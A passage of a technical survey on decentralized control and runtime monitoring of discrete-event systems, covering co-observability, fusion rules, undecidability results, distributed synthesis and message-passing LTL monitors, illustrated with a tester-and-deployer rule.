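After b, enforcer 1 cannot rule out bb and enforcer 2 cannot rule out ab, so neither knows that c is legal. They can still ensure that c happens after b and nowhere else by allowing c when they are unsure. Enforcer 1 blocks c only when it has seen an a, and enforcer 2 blocks c only when it has seen two b's.

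Ritsuka and Rudie refined the knowledge account in an earlier paper, *Do What You Know* (2021). They noticed that Ricker and Rudie's 2007 version of the condition required correct decisions even after illegal traces. Working enforcers never let those traces occur, so an enforcer can ignore them when inferring what may have happened. This makes more problems solvable but also makes each enforcer's knowledge depend on the others working. If one breaks down and an illegal trace occurs, another may draw false conclusions from correct observations.

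### Combining local decisions

So far, an event has been able to happen only if every enforcer that can block it enables it. Control theorists call this rule conjunctive fusion. Under disjunctive fusion, the event happens if at least one of these enforcers enables it. As Qiu, Kumar and Chandra explain in *Decentralized Control of Discrete Event Systems Using Prioritized Composition with Exclusion*, an enforcer that can't determine whether to allow an event enables it by default under conjunctive fusion and disables it by default under disjunctive fusion.

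Disjunctive fusion has its own version of co-observability, which requires that whenever an event is legal, some enforcer that controls it can determine that enabling it is safe. In the example above, no enforcer can determine this after b, so disjunctive fusion fails even though conjunctive fusion works.

Suppose the legal and illegal cases are swapped, so that c is illegal after b and legal after a, ab and bb. Conjunctive fusion then fails because after b no enforcer has observed enough to block c. Disjunctive fusion works because enforcer 1 enables c if it has seen an a, enforcer 2 enables it if it has seen two b's, and neither enables it after b alone. Each scheme can therefore solve problems that the other cannot. Ritsuka and Rudie credit Yoo and Lafortune with establishing this in 2002, years after both schemes had appeared. Yoo and Lafortune also let designers choose a scheme separately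 for each event.

Even that choice may not be enough. Suppose every run begins with x or y, which both enforcers observe. The original version of the example applies after x, and the swapped version applies after y. Conjunctive fusion for c then fails in runs that begin with y, and disjunctive fusion fails in runs that begin with x.

Yoo and Lafortune's conditional decisions, published in 2004, solve this problem. In the form that *Do What You Know* describes, an enforcer can vote *on*, *off* or *weak off*, or it can abstain. *Weak off* means "block this unless someone else is sure that it should happen". The votes combine as follows:

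- *On* allows the event, even if another enforcer votes *weak off*.
- *Off* blocks it. An enforcer votes *on* or *off* only when it is sure, so the two never conflict.
- *Weak off* blocks it if nobody votes *on*.
- If everyone abstains, the event can happen.

In runs that begin with x, each enforcer votes *off* when it knows that c is illegal and abstains otherwise, which reproduces the conjunctive solution. c is also illegal after the trace yb. Enforcer 1 has seen only y, so it cannot tell whether the trace is yb or ybb. It can safely vote *weak off*, because after ybb, when c is legal, enforcer 2 would have seen two b's and would vote *on*. Enforcer 2 cannot tell whether the trace is yb or yab. It also votes *weak off*, because after yab enforcer 1 would have seen the a and would vote *on*. With two *weak off* votes and no *on* votes, c does not happen.

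Each enforcer here relies on what the other would know in a different situation. *Decentralized Decision-Making for Finite-State Systems over Finite Alphabets is Undecidable* (Yin, 2026) describes later schemes that extend such reasoning to N levels but require a larger set of possible votes.

These schemes avoid communication only in a narrow sense. The enforcers send each other nothing, but in Yin's general model each one sends its vote to a fusion center, which combines the current votes and has no memory. Switches in series or in parallel can combine the votes for the two simple schemes. Conditional votes need a component that both enforcers can reach, and the event has to wait for that component's decision.

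### Detecting a violation is a different problem

An enforcer has to decide about the next event before it happens, while a monitor can judge a trace that has already occurred. Tripakis and Rudie showed that the ability to prevent violations doesn't imply the ability to recognize them, or vice versa.

They compared two conditions for detection. K is jointly observable if, for every pair of a legal and an illegal trace that the plant can produce, at least one observer can tell the two apart. Someone who collected all the local traces could then always tell whether the global trace was legal. No algorithm can decide in every case whether K is jointly observable. The stricter condition, "at least one can tell", requires that for every trace the plant can produce, at least one observer knows from its own local trace alone whether the global trace is legal. The others may be unsure, but none may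 give a wrong answer.

Tripakis and Rudie use an example to show that the two conditions differ. One observer sees only a and the other sees only b. The legal traces are (ab)\*, meaning ab repeated zero or more times. The possible traces are (ab)\*b\*, which may have extra b's at the end. The observers judge only complete traces of this form.

| Complete trace | Observer 1 has seen | Observer 2 has seen | Legal? |
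|---|---|---|---|
| ab | a | b | yes |
| abb | a | bb | no |
| abab | aa | bb | yes |

A collector can count the events. A trace is legal if it has equal numbers of a's and b's and illegal if it has more b's than a's, so K is jointly observable. After abb, however, observer 1 has seen the same events as after ab, and observer 2 has seen the same events as after abab. Both ab and abab are legal, so neither observer can tell that abb is illegal.

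A report of bounded length from observer 1 at the end would not be enough either. Observer 1 would then have only finitely many possible reports, so it would have to send the same one for two different numbers of a's, m < n. Observer 2 sees n b's both when ab is repeated n times and when ab is repeated m times and followed by n − m extra b's. Observer 1 sends the same report for both traces, but only the first is legal. Joint observability therefore allows the collector to receive reports of unlimited length.

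The tester and deployer example shows that enforcers can uphold a rule even when their records could not reveal a violation. Suppose T has a veto, as before, but its observations are unchanged. The rule is now co-observable, so the enforcers can uphold it. Yet the legal sequence *deploy, fail* and the illegal sequence *fail, deploy* leave the same records, because in both T sees one failure and D sees one deployment. If the enforcers only recorded events and blocked nothing, their combined records would not show whether the rule had been broken. T can still prevent a violation, because it sees the failure as it happens and blocks every deployment from then on.

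Now suppose T has no veto but sees deployments as well as test results. T sees every event, so at least one observer can always tell whether a trace violates the property. But D is again the only enforcer that can block a deployment, and it still cannot see failures. T will detect every violation, but only after the deployment has gone ahead.

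## Can an algorithm tell whether suitable local enforcers exist?

For the tester and the deployer, comparing two short traces was enough to show that no suitable enforcers exist. Checking a plant with thousands of states requires an algorithm, and whether there is one depends on what the designer wants. If the designer has fixed the exact set K of traces that the plant should produce, the algorithm only has to check whether K is controllable and co-observable. If the designer will instead accept any enforcers that keep the plant within the rule and allow a required minimum of behaviour, many different sets of traces would be acceptable. Even when suitable enforcers exist, they may be far larger than the plant they control.

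Finite automata describe both the plant and its legal traces below, except where the rule is an LTL formula. A question is decidable if some algorithm always halts with the correct answer, and undecidable otherwise.

### Checking an exact set of traces

Rudie and Willems gave a fast test of co-observability for two enforcers. It searches for a legal trace s after which some event σ must be blocked and, for each enforcer that can block σ, a legal trace that the enforcer cannot distinguish from s but after which σ is legal. Co-observability fails if the test finds such traces.

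The test extends s and the two lookalikes step by step. If an enforcer sees an event, s and that enforcer's lookalike must take it together. Otherwise, either trace can take it alone. The algorithm needs to store only the state that each trace has reached in the automaton for K and the state that s has reached in the plant.

In the deployment example, the automaton for K has the states *clean* and *failed*, and all three traces start in *clean*. A test then fails. T sees the failure, so s and T's lookalike both move to *failed*. D does not see it, so D's lookalike can stay in *clean*. A deployment is now illegal after s but legal after D's lookalike, and only D can block it, so the search finds a counterexample. If D could see failures, its lookalike would also have to move to *failed*, and the search would find no counterexample.

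If the automaton for K has m states and the plant has p, the search covers at most m³p combinations, or eight in this example. Each extra enforcer needs another lookalike, which multiplies this limit by m, so the test takes polynomial time for any fixed number of enforcers. *Recent Results on Computational Issues in Supervisory Control* (Rohloff and Lafortune, 2003) reports that the problem is PSPACE-complete if the number of enforcers is unbounded.

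The detection condition "at least one can tell" is also decidable. Tripakis and Rudie proved that it can be checked in O(pⁿ⁺²mⁿ⁺¹) steps for n observers, so each extra observer multiplies the bound by pm.

### Why building enforcers can cost more than checking

Rudie and Willems also pointed out that no polynomial-time algorithm can construct the enforcers in every case where they exist. The test can follow one lookalike per enforcer at a time, because a single counterexample shows that no suitable enforcers exist. But a working enforcer has to account for every trace that fits its observations. The standard construction gives it one state for each set of states the plant might be in, and a plant with p states has 2ᵖ such sets.

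A small example shows that this growth can be unavoidable. Suppose a plant emits a stream of bits that an enforcer can see. An event the enforcer cannot see marks one bit just after it appears. When the marked bit is the tenth most recent, the plant can attempt an action c, which is legal if the marked bit is 0 and illegal if it is 1. About 25 states are enough for the plant, because it only has to store the marked bit and count to ten. The enforcer cannot tell which bit is marked, so it has to remember the last ten, which takes at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. If the plant counts to twenty instead, about 45 states are enough for it, but the enforcer needs more than a million.

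A designer does not have to write out all these states in advance, because the enforcer can update its set of possible plant states after each observation. The set never has more than p members, so storing it takes little memory. Rohloff and Lafortune discuss such online methods as a way to avoid the computation needed to construct enforcers in advance.

### Allowing a range of behaviour

Suppose that K contains all the legal traces and that A, a subset of K, contains the ones that the enforcers must allow. They may also allow any other traces in K. For safety rules, with no requirement that the plant can finish its tasks, an algorithm can decide whether suitable enforcers exist. It computes the smallest controllable and co-observable set that contains A and every prefix of A's traces. The enforcers cannot allow A without allowing everything in this set, so suitable enforcers exist if and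 only if the set lies within K.

In the original deployment system, no suitable enforcers exist if at least one trace in A contains a deployment. D must allow the first deployment in that trace and, because it observes no test results, it will also allow one after a failed test. If the traces in A contain only test results, D can block every deployment.

Even for a single enforcer, no polynomial-time algorithm can answer the range question unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. With two enforcers, the question becomes undecidable if they must also keep the plant always able to complete a task. An algorithm can still decide whether a single enforcer can keep the plant within the rule and always able to finish. Rohloff and Lafortune describe two proofs of undecidability, one by Lamouchi and Thistle that starts from the halting problem and one by Tripakis that starts from a puzzle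 about matching words. Tripakis's proof works even if A is empty. Thistle (2005) returned to the subject in *Undecidability in decentralized supervision*.

The progress requirement makes such a difference because enforcers can no longer simply allow as few events as possible. One may have to allow extra events so that a task can finish, and which extra events are safe depends on what the other allows. Enforcers can also signal through the plant. If enforcer 1 allows one event and blocks another, enforcer 2 may be able to infer what enforcer 1 has seen. *Decentralized Observation Problems* (Tripakis, 2005) explains that some plants let enforcers pass on their observations this way. For such plants, deciding whether suitable enforcers exist is at least as hard as deciding whether their combined records would reveal a violation.

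### How two records can encode a computation

That second problem, joint observability, is undecidable for two or more observers. Tripakis first proved this using Post's Correspondence Problem, a puzzle with dominoes that each have one word on the top half and another on the bottom. The player has unlimited copies of each domino and must lay down one or more so that the top and bottom rows spell the same word. For example, if domino 1 has *a* above *ab* and domino 2 has *ba* above *a*, laying down 1 and then 2 gives *aba* in both rows.

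A small plant can encode any such puzzle as a question about observation. The plant first secretly chooses the top or bottom row. It then picks dominoes one at a time, and for each one emits the letters on the chosen half, followed by the domino's number. Traces from the top row are legal, and those from the bottom row are illegal. Observer 1 sees only letters, and observer 2 sees only numbers.

| Hidden choice | Rest of the trace | Observer 1 has seen | Observer 2 has seen | Legal? |
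|---|---|---|---|---|
| top | a, 1, b, a, 2 | aba | 12 | yes |
| bottom | a, b, 1, a, 2 | aba | 12 | no |

The records are identical because the dominoes solve the puzzle. Conversely, if a legal and an illegal trace leave the same two records, they use the same dominoes in the same order and spell the same word, so those dominoes solve the puzzle. The rule is therefore jointly observable if and only if the puzzle has no solution.

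No algorithm can solve every such puzzle, because dominoes can simulate a computer. In the standard construction, both rows spell out the successive steps of a computation, but one row stays a step behind the other. The rows can match only if each step follows correctly from the one before, and the shorter row can catch up only if the computation halts. The plant needs little memory, since it only has to remember which row it chose and where it is on the current domino. The two records can grow without limit, so they provide whatever memory the computation needs.

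Ritsuka and Rudie (2022), in *Equivalence of Decentralized Observation, Diagnosis, and Control Problems in Discrete-event Systems*, showed that this difficulty carries over to control. They proved that decentralized observation, diagnosis, and control problems are Turing equivalent, meaning that an algorithm for any one class would yield algorithms for the other two. To turn an observation problem into a control problem, they add an event γ that can occur after a complete trace and is legal only if the trace was legal. Deciding whether to block γ is then the same as deciding whether the trace was legal. To turn a control problem into an observation problem, they ask, for each controllable event, whether observers can distinguish the traces after which it is legal from those after which it is illegal. Diagnosis, which means detecting a hidden fault within a fixed number of steps, becomes an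 observation problem if the observers have to recognize the traces in which a fault occurred at least that many steps ago.

No algorithm can decide in every case whether suitable enforcers exist if the designer may combine their reports in any way. The problem is decidable under conjunctive fusion, where an event happens only if no enforcer blocks it. Limiting the size of the reports does not by itself make the problem decidable. Yin proved that it is undecidable even for two enforcers that each cast a one-bit vote, if the event happens exactly when the votes differ.

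Under conjunctive fusion, an enforcer that cannot tell whether to allow an event can safely allow it by default. Yin's rule has no safe default, because changing either vote always changes the outcome. Enforcer 1's vote after one local trace determines enforcer 2's vote after a matching trace, which in turn determines another of enforcer 1's votes. Such chains can be arbitrarily long. Yin used these chains to encode the Thue word problem, the undecidable problem of whether a set of two-way replacement rules can turn one word into another.

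### Synthesis and information forks

Computer scientists found a similar limit in distributed synthesis, where an algorithm receives an LTL formula and must construct a program for each of several processes so that together they satisfy the formula whatever inputs arrive. The processes choose their own outputs, whereas the enforcers above can only block events. Pnueli and Rosner (1990), in *Distributed Reactive Systems Are Hard to Synthesize*, proved that distributed synthesis is undecidable even for two processes that receive separate inputs and cannot communicate.

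An architecture specifies which process receives which information. Finkbeiner and Schewe (2005) showed in *Uniform Distributed Synthesis* that synthesis is undecidable for an architecture exactly when it contains an information fork. A fork exists if two processes each receive information from the environment, directly or through other processes, that the other cannot deduce. Checking for a fork takes O(n²v) steps for n processes and v variables.

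Pnueli and Rosner's architecture has a fork, in which the environment sends a signal a to process P and a separate signal b to process Q. For any Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer, Finkbeiner and Schewe construct a formula that requires each process to print the machine's computation as a series of snapshots once it receives a start signal. The formula fixes the first two snapshots and requires that if one process prints a snapshot while the other prints its successor, the next snapshots they print are related in the same way.

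Suppose both processes print the first i snapshots correctly. The environment can start Q late enough that Q prints snapshot i − 1 while P prints snapshot i. Q then prints snapshot i, so P must print the correct snapshot i + 1. P cannot observe when Q started, so it must print that snapshot correctly every time. The same argument applies to Q, and by induction both must print the true computation. The formula also requires both to print the machine's halting symbol, which they can do only if the machine halts. An algorithm for synthesis would therefore solve the halting problem.

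If the environment also sends a to Q, the fork disappears, because Q then has all of P's information and can work out what P will do. Finkbeiner and Schewe's algorithm ranks the processes by how much information they have and eliminates them one at a time, starting with the best informed. For specifications in the μ-calculus, a logic that can express more than LTL, this takes n-exponential time if n processes have different levels of information, which is doubly exponential for two processes.

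A tester with a veto and a deployer also form a fork, since T sees test results that D does not and D sees deployment attempts that T does not. Yet the deployment rule is easy to enforce in that arrangement. A fork means that no algorithm can handle every LTL formula for an architecture, but many individual formulas are still easy. A rule can also be impossible to enforce in an architecture without a fork. In the original system, T can neither veto nor report, so only D makes decisions and there is no fork. The algorithm would correctly determine that no suitable enforcers exist.

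Messages can remove a fork, but only if they are reliable enough. *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries* (Bollig, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) studies two processes that send each other everything they know in every round. At least one of the two messages always arrives, but a sender may not learn whether its own did. Synthesis is still undecidable. Each round has three possible outcomes, so r rounds have 3ʳ possible delivery histories, and a formula can use this growing uncertainty to store numbers of any size. The paper also proves that if a finite automaton describes which deliveries can fail, synthesis is decidable exactly when the two processes can repeatedly reach agreement within a bounded time.

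### Ways around undecidability

If designers limit each enforcer to at most N states, an algorithm can try every possibility, because there are only finitely many such automata. Even an automaton with five states and three observable events has 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, possible transition tables. If the search fails, larger enforcers may still work. The algorithm could keep raising N until it finds finite-state enforcers, but it would run forever if none exist. Finkbeiner and Schewe note that the search has to enumerate programs only for enough processes to remove every fork, and their synthesis algorithm can handle the remaining processes.

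Another option is to consider only traces up to a fixed length. Every question here is then decidable because there are finitely many cases, but the answer does not cover longer traces. If the enforcers can halt the plant at the limit, they can still guarantee a safety rule, though the plant does no further work. Tripakis notes that even these finite problems can be hard.

Restricting the plant can also help. Joint observability is decidable for the plants considered in Tripakis's *Distributed Observation Problems*, where two neighbouring events can always swap places if no single observer sees both. It holds if an observer with the combined view could judge whether each trace is legal and if swapping such events never changes whether a trace is legal. The second condition excludes rules about the order of events at different components, including the deployment rule, because swapping the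 events in *deploy, fail* makes a legal trace illegal.

In *Supervisory Control under Partial Observation*, Miao, Komenda and colleagues (2026) similarly found a restriction that makes two otherwise undecidable conditions decidable. Designers use these conditions when they build enforcers from a simplified model of a plant. Checking them becomes PSPACE-complete if every loop in the plant contains an event that is both observable and part of the simplified model. The plant then cannot run for long without such an event, which rules out long stretches of activity that appear only in the observations or only in the simplified model.

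Designers can also make the rule easier to divide. A rule is separable if it holds exactly when each component follows its own local rule. *Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages* cites a proof that no algorithm can, in general, find a largest separable part of a rule that is not separable. The paper's method avoids this problem by having the enforcers share selected observations. Any rule becomes separable if they share enough, but this requires a network and a message for every occurrence of a shared event.

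## How do monitors that exchange messages check a global formula?

Local enforcers that share all their observations can match a single enforcer with their combined powers, but sharing everything takes many messages. Researchers in decentralized monitoring study how much the components need to send. Because monitors don't change the system's behavior, these researchers can set aside the problem of intervening in time and focus on how soon some monitor can reach a correct verdict about the whole system, and with how much overhead.

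Bauer and Falcone give the example of a car that should warn its occupants if anyone is sitting without a seat belt once the car reaches a certain speed. The speed, seat and belt sensors belong to different components, which share a bus with safety-critical systems. Sending every reading to a central monitor would fill the bus with unnecessary traffic, so the local monitors should send only what is needed to check the rule.

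The algorithm assumes that all components share a clock. At each tick, every component records which of its own facts hold. A message sent at one tick is available to its recipient at the next.

### Formula progression

The algorithm builds on formula progression, a way of checking an LTL formula one event at a time. Progression uses the expansion laws to compute, from a formula and the current event, the formula that the rest of the trace must satisfy. P(ψ, σ) denotes the result of progressing ψ through the event σ.

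| Formula | Result of progressing it through σ |
|---|---|
| a | true if a holds in σ, otherwise false |
| X ψ | ψ |
| G ψ | P(ψ, σ) ∧ G ψ |
| F ψ | P(ψ, σ) ∨ F ψ |
| ψ U χ | P(χ, σ) ∨ (P(ψ, σ) ∧ (ψ U χ)) |

For ¬, ∧ and ∨, progression applies to each part separately. The rules guarantee that for every event σ and every infinite trace w,

σw satisfies ψ if and only if w satisfies P(ψ, σ).

A monitor can forget each event after processing it, because the new formula contains everything needed to judge the rest of the trace. If the formula becomes "false", the trace so far is a bad prefix. If it becomes "true", every continuation complies. The formula ¬p U init, for example, stays the same until p or init occurs.

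### Passing on what a monitor cannot see

A local monitor cannot apply the first rule in the table to facts it does not observe. Monitor D, at the deploying agent, never observes a failed test. If it treated "a test failed" as false for that reason, it would conclude at each step that the deployment rule had held.

Bauer and Falcone's monitors instead replace an unseen fact with a reference to the past. Write Y a for "a held at the previous step". A monitor that cannot evaluate a replaces it with Y a, and if it still cannot evaluate the reference one step later, it adds another Y. Each monitor also stores its own recent observations, so it can resolve references that reach it from elsewhere. At every step, a monitor does the following:

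1. It joins any formulas it has received to its own with "and".
2. It progresses the result using its current and stored observations.
3. If the result is "true" or "false", it reports that verdict.
4. If the result refers to a past fact that it cannot see, it sends the whole formula to a monitor that can see the oldest such fact. It then has no formula of its own until another one arrives.

The deployment rule shows how this works with two monitors. Let

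φ = G(fail → G ¬deploy).

Monitor T observes only failures, and monitor D observes only deployments. Both start with φ. One step can now contain several facts, and the formula also forbids a deployment in the same step as a failure. Suppose a deployment happens at step 0, and a failure and a second deployment both happen at step 1.

| Step | Facts | T's result | D's result | Message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
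| 0 | deploy | φ | ¬Y fail ∧ φ | D sends its formula to T |
| 1 | fail, deploy | ¬Y deploy ∧ G ¬deploy | no formula | T sends its formula to D |
| 2 | none | no formula | false | none |

At step 0, T observes no test failure, so the step complies whatever D observes, and T keeps φ. D observes a deployment, which is allowed only if no test failed in the same step. D cannot check that condition, so it sends it to T along with φ.

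At step 1, T looks up step 0 in its record, finds no failure and removes ¬Y fail. It also detects the new failure, which bans deployments at this step and all later ones. (Progression also returns φ, but G ¬deploy makes it redundant.) T cannot observe whether a deployment took place at step 1, so it sends the formula to D. At step 2, D finds the deployment in its record and reports a violation.

The monitors exchanged two messages. If each component had reported to a central monitor at both of the first two steps, the components would have sent four messages, but the central monitor would have had the information from step 1 without this extra exchange. D reached its verdict one step after the violation. If the second deployment had taken place at step 2 instead, T's message would already have arrived, and D would have detected the violation as it happened.

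### How late a verdict can be

A formula may have to visit several monitors, one per step, before the monitors have resolved all its references. Bauer and Falcone proved that with n monitors no reference reaches back more than n steps, so each monitor has to store only its last n observations. They also proved that whenever a central monitor would reach "true" or "false", some local monitor reaches the same verdict within n further steps. Local monitors never reach a verdict that a central monitor would not.

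Their three-monitor example uses the formula F(a ∧ b ∧ c), and each monitor observes one of the three facts. All three facts hold at step 1. The first two monitors each send their formula to the third, which checks c and passes on the remaining formula. At step 3, two monitors detect that the trace has satisfied the formula.

In simulations with three components, Bauer and Falcone compared the algorithm with a central monitor that receives every component's event at every step. For 1,000 random formulas of the largest size they tested, the central monitor needed an average of 35.4 messages to reach a verdict, while the local monitors needed 9.9. The local monitors took 12.4 steps on average, compared with 11.8 for the central monitor. For formulas based on patterns common in real specifications, the local monitors sent between 4% and 22% as many messages as the central monitor, and their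 average extra delay was always below one step.

These figures measure the number of messages but not their size. A report to the central monitor describes one event at one component, but a message between local monitors contains a whole formula, which can grow as references accumulate. The central monitor in this comparison also receives reports about facts that have not changed or do not matter, which a better protocol could leave out.

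### A collector, a travelling formula or a tree

In *Organising LTL Monitors over Distributed Systems with a Global Clock*, Colombo and Falcone repeated the comparison with a more efficient collector and also measured the amount of data. They distinguish three arrangements. In orchestration, one collector receives observations from all the other monitors and checks the formula alone. In migration, monitors pass the formula to one another, as in Bauer and Falcone's algorithm. In choreography, which Colombo and Falcone added, the formula is split into a fixed tree.

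For the formula G(X(a₁ ∧ c₁) ∨ (b₁ ∧ b₂)), the component that observes b₁ and b₂ can hold the main formula, with a placeholder for X(a₁ ∧ c₁). The component that observes c₁ holds X(a₁ ∧ c₁), with a placeholder for a₁, and the component that observes a₁ reports its value. Results are sent up the tree, so the main monitor receives the result for a₁ ∧ c₁ and does not need the two values separately.

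In the experiment, the collector received only true facts that appeared in the formula. The table shows the average amount of data sent, counting one unit for each fact, operator, verdict or instruction to restart part of the tree. In the "grouped" formulas, facts from the same component tended to appear next to one another.

| Formulas | Collector | Travelling formula | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size about 4, random | 21.8 | 108.0 | 23.0 |
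| Size about 4, grouped | 28.5 | 23.1 | 2.7 |
| Size about 8, random | 193.1 | 944.8 | 1,042.0 |
| Size about 8, grouped | 103.1 | 204.6 | 96.7 |

For random formulas of size 8, the travelling formula needed 27 messages, compared with 193 for the collector, but almost five times as much data. The tree did best when each component could evaluate a large part of the formula by itself. Otherwise, the monitors sent many messages just to maintain it, because progressing an "until" formula creates new copies of its parts, which the monitors have to set up again for the next step. In most of the experiments, these maintenance messages made up more than half of the tree's total.

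Colombo and Falcone also let the tree's monitors exchange as many rounds of messages as they needed between two steps of the system, while the travelling formula could move only once per step. The tree therefore had no delay in these experiments, but it needed more messages per step. If the monitors were limited to one round per step, Colombo and Falcone expect a delay that depends on the depth of the tree.

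A collector receives the relevant facts from every component, so an attacker who breaks into it can read them all. In the other two arrangements, generally no single component receives all of these facts.

### Tracking an automaton instead of a formula

The size of a travelling formula is hard to predict because it depends on the observations and on how well the monitors simplify the formula. Without simplification, even G true grows at every step, starting with true ∧ G true. *Efficient LTL Decentralized Monitoring Framework Using Formula Simplification Table* (2018) addresses part of the problem with a precomputed table of progressions, which the monitors use to plan the order in which they pass on observations.

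*On the Monitoring of Decentralized Specifications Semantics, Properties, Analysis, and Simulation* (El-Hokayem and Falcone, 2018) replaces the formula with an automaton. For each step and each state, a monitor stores a condition under which the automaton is in that state at that step. An automaton for the deployment rule can have the states *clean*, *failed* and *violated*. If it starts in *clean*, the conditions after step 1 are as follows, where fail₁ means that a test failed at step 1.

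| State after step 1 | Condition | After T fills in fail₁ = true |
|---|---|---|
| clean | ¬fail₁ | false |
| failed | fail₁ ∧ ¬deploy₁ | ¬deploy₁ |
| violated | fail₁ ∧ deploy₁ | deploy₁ |

T can send the last column to D. If D observed a deployment at step 1, it determines that the automaton is in *violated*. Every fact has a time stamp, so monitors that have received the same information always reach the same result, even if the messages arrived out of order.

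Once a monitor has determined the state at some step, it can discard everything earlier. The record therefore grows only while the state remains unknown. If that takes at most δ steps, the automaton has |Q| states and the longest condition on a transition has size L, then the size of the record is at most

δ² · |Q| · L.

The monitors no longer rewrite temporal formulas, but they still have to simplify Boolean expressions, which can take exponential time in the size of the expression. A designer can estimate the largest message from δ and the automaton. With one travelling record and n components, δ is at most n − 1, so the message size grows with the square of the number of components. A collector and a tree send more messages, but each message is small and has a bounded size.

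El-Hokayem and Falcone adapted all three arrangements to this record and simulated them on random formulas. The table gives averages for six components on one set of traces. The last two columns are per step.

| Arrangement | Delay in steps | Messages | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collector | 0.70 | 6.98 | 96.1 |
| Travelling record | 1.82 | 0.53 | 133.2 |
| Tree | 2.59 | 5.80 | 51.5 |

Individual runs differed widely from these averages, above all for the travelling record, whose standard deviation for data was 313.4. The record's results also depended on its route. In the table, it always went to the component that could resolve its oldest open fact. When it visited the components in a fixed rotation instead, the delay rose to 2.82 steps and the data to 210.0.

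A poorly designed tree can perform far worse than these averages. El-Hokayem and Falcone also tested six specifications of Chiron, a user interface system in which a dispatcher passes events to the parts of the program that draw the screen. On traces of 279 steps, the tree had average delays of about 134 and 117 steps for two of the specifications. The method for building the tree assigned each part of a formula to the component with the most facts in that part, which here created long chains of monitors waiting for one another.

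In some trees, a monitor may wait forever. The formula G F a requires a to hold infinitely often, which no finite trace can confirm or rule out. G F a ∧ ¬G F a is a contradiction, so a monitor for the whole formula can report "false" immediately. If a tree gives each half to a separate monitor, neither monitor ever reaches a verdict. El-Hokayem and Falcone therefore propose checking before deployment that every monitor in a tree can always still reach a verdict and that no monitors depend on one another in a circle.

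### Monitoring without a shared clock

All these methods rely on a shared clock to order observations. Colombo and Falcone note that their correctness proof fails without one, because the system's events no longer have a single known order.

Suppose the testing agent records a failure and the deploying agent records a deployment, but neither record contains a usable time. If the testing agent sent a message after the failure and the deploying agent received it before deploying, we still know the failure came first. Two events are concurrent if no such chain of messages leads from either one to the other. Processes can track order and concurrency by attaching counters, known as vector clocks, to their messages.

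| Messages between the agents | Possible orders | Verdict on the deployment rule |
|---|---|---|
| From tester after *fail* to deployer before *deploy* | *fail, deploy* | false |
| From deployer after *deploy* to tester before *fail* | *deploy, fail* | inconclusive |
| None | either | false for one order, inconclusive for the other |

In the last case, even a collector with both complete records can only report that one possible order violates the rule and the other does not.

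The number of possible orders grows quickly. Two processes with ten events each and no messages between them allow 184,756 orders. A monitor can avoid checking each order by tracking only how many events each process may have completed. This number ranges from zero to ten for each process, which gives 11 × 11 = 121 global states. For each global state, the monitor can store the automaton states that at least one order leads to. With ten such processes, however, there are 11¹⁰ global states, or about 26 billion.

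Mostafa and Bonakdarpour (2015) developed a sound and complete method for this setting in *Decentralized Runtime Verification of LTL Specifications in Distributed Systems*. It uses the verdicts "true", "false" and "inconclusive". Each process has its own copy of the monitor automaton and keeps a set of possible verdicts when concurrent events allow more than one. To limit the number of global states, the method draws on slicing, which simplifies a distributed computation with respect to a particular condition. In the deployment system, for instance, a passed test never changes the automaton's state, so the monitors can ignore how passes and deployments were interleaved and concentrate on failures.

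Some methods reduce communication further by attaching monitoring information to messages that the program sends anyway. Bonakdarpour, Fraigniaud and colleagues note in *Decentralized Asynchronous Crash-Resilient Runtime Verification* that one such method may miss some violations if the processes rarely communicate, because the monitors then learn little about one another.

Real systems often have nearly synchronized clocks, which greatly helps in determining the order of events. If two clocks never differ by more than ε, and one event has a time stamp more than ε later than another, then it happened later. Otherwise, the clock that gave the later stamp would have been more than ε ahead of the other clock when the earlier-stamped event occurred. The order of two events can be in doubt only if their time stamps are within ε of each other.

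In the earlier example of two processes with ten events each, suppose that each process produces one event per second, the two events in each second have nearly the same time stamp, and the clocks differ by at most ten milliseconds. Only the two events within each pair can swap places, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of the 184,756 orders remain. The monitors can finish checking each pair before the next one occurs if their messages arrive within the second. But bounded clock error does not resolve the order within a pair, so if a failure and a deployment have time stamps five milliseconds apart, the verdict is as uncertain as before.

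*Decentralized Runtime Verification for LTL Properties Using Global Clock* (2019) studies an intermediate case in which processes act asynchronously but share a clock, so the order of events is known.

### Monitors that can crash

So far, a monitor that lacks information could wait for a message. If monitors can crash and there is no limit on how slow they can be, waiting is unsafe, because a crashed monitor looks the same as a slow one. Each monitor must then give a verdict after a limited number of exchanges, even if it has not heard from all the others. The monitors may have different information, and in general they cannot agree on one verdict.

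Bonakdarpour and colleagues therefore let monitors give different verdicts, but require a fixed rule that turns the set of verdicts into the one a central monitor would have given. The system pauses after each event until all working monitors have finished. The rule has to give the correct verdict only if no monitor crashes during that step, because a monitor that crashes may have been the only one to observe some fact.

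"True", "false" and "inconclusive" are too coarse for this purpose, and the paper starts from four verdicts that central monitors already use. They split "inconclusive" into "presumably true" and "presumably false", depending on whether the trace would satisfy the formula if it ended now. Even four verdicts can be too few. The paper's example concerns two kinds of request, r₁ and r₂, and their acknowledgements, a₁ and a₂. For i = 1 and i = 2, the trace must satisfy

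(G ¬aᵢ ∧ G ¬rᵢ) ∨ ((¬aᵢ U rᵢ) ∧ F aᵢ).

The formula means that either neither the request nor its acknowledgement ever occurs, or both occur and no acknowledgement comes before the request. Two monitors, M₁ and M₂, each observe some of the facts, write them to shared memory and read what is there. A monitor with no information about a fact assumes the fact is false. The table shows two possible runs of a single step.

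| Facts that hold | M₁ has information on | M₁'s verdict | M₂ has information on | M₂'s verdict | Central verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁, a₁ | all but a₁ | presumably false | all four | presumably true | presumably true |
| r₁, a₁, r₂ | all four | presumably false | all but r₂ | presumably true | presumably false |

In the first run, M₁ reads the memory before M₂ has written to it, so M₁ sees a request without an acknowledgement. In the second run, M₂ reads first and misses the second request. Each monitor gives the same verdict in both runs, but the correct answers differ, so no rule for combining the verdicts can be right both times. This happens even though neither monitor crashes, because the faster monitor cannot wait for the slower one, which might have crashed.

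The difficulty comes from how often new information can reverse a verdict. With no facts, the example formula is satisfied. Adding r₁ makes it unsatisfied, adding a₁ makes it satisfied again, and adding r₂ and then a₂ reverses the verdict twice more. The paper calls the largest possible number of such reversals within one step the formula's alternation number, which is 4 here. For a single request and acknowledgement, it is 2, and the four verdicts are enough.

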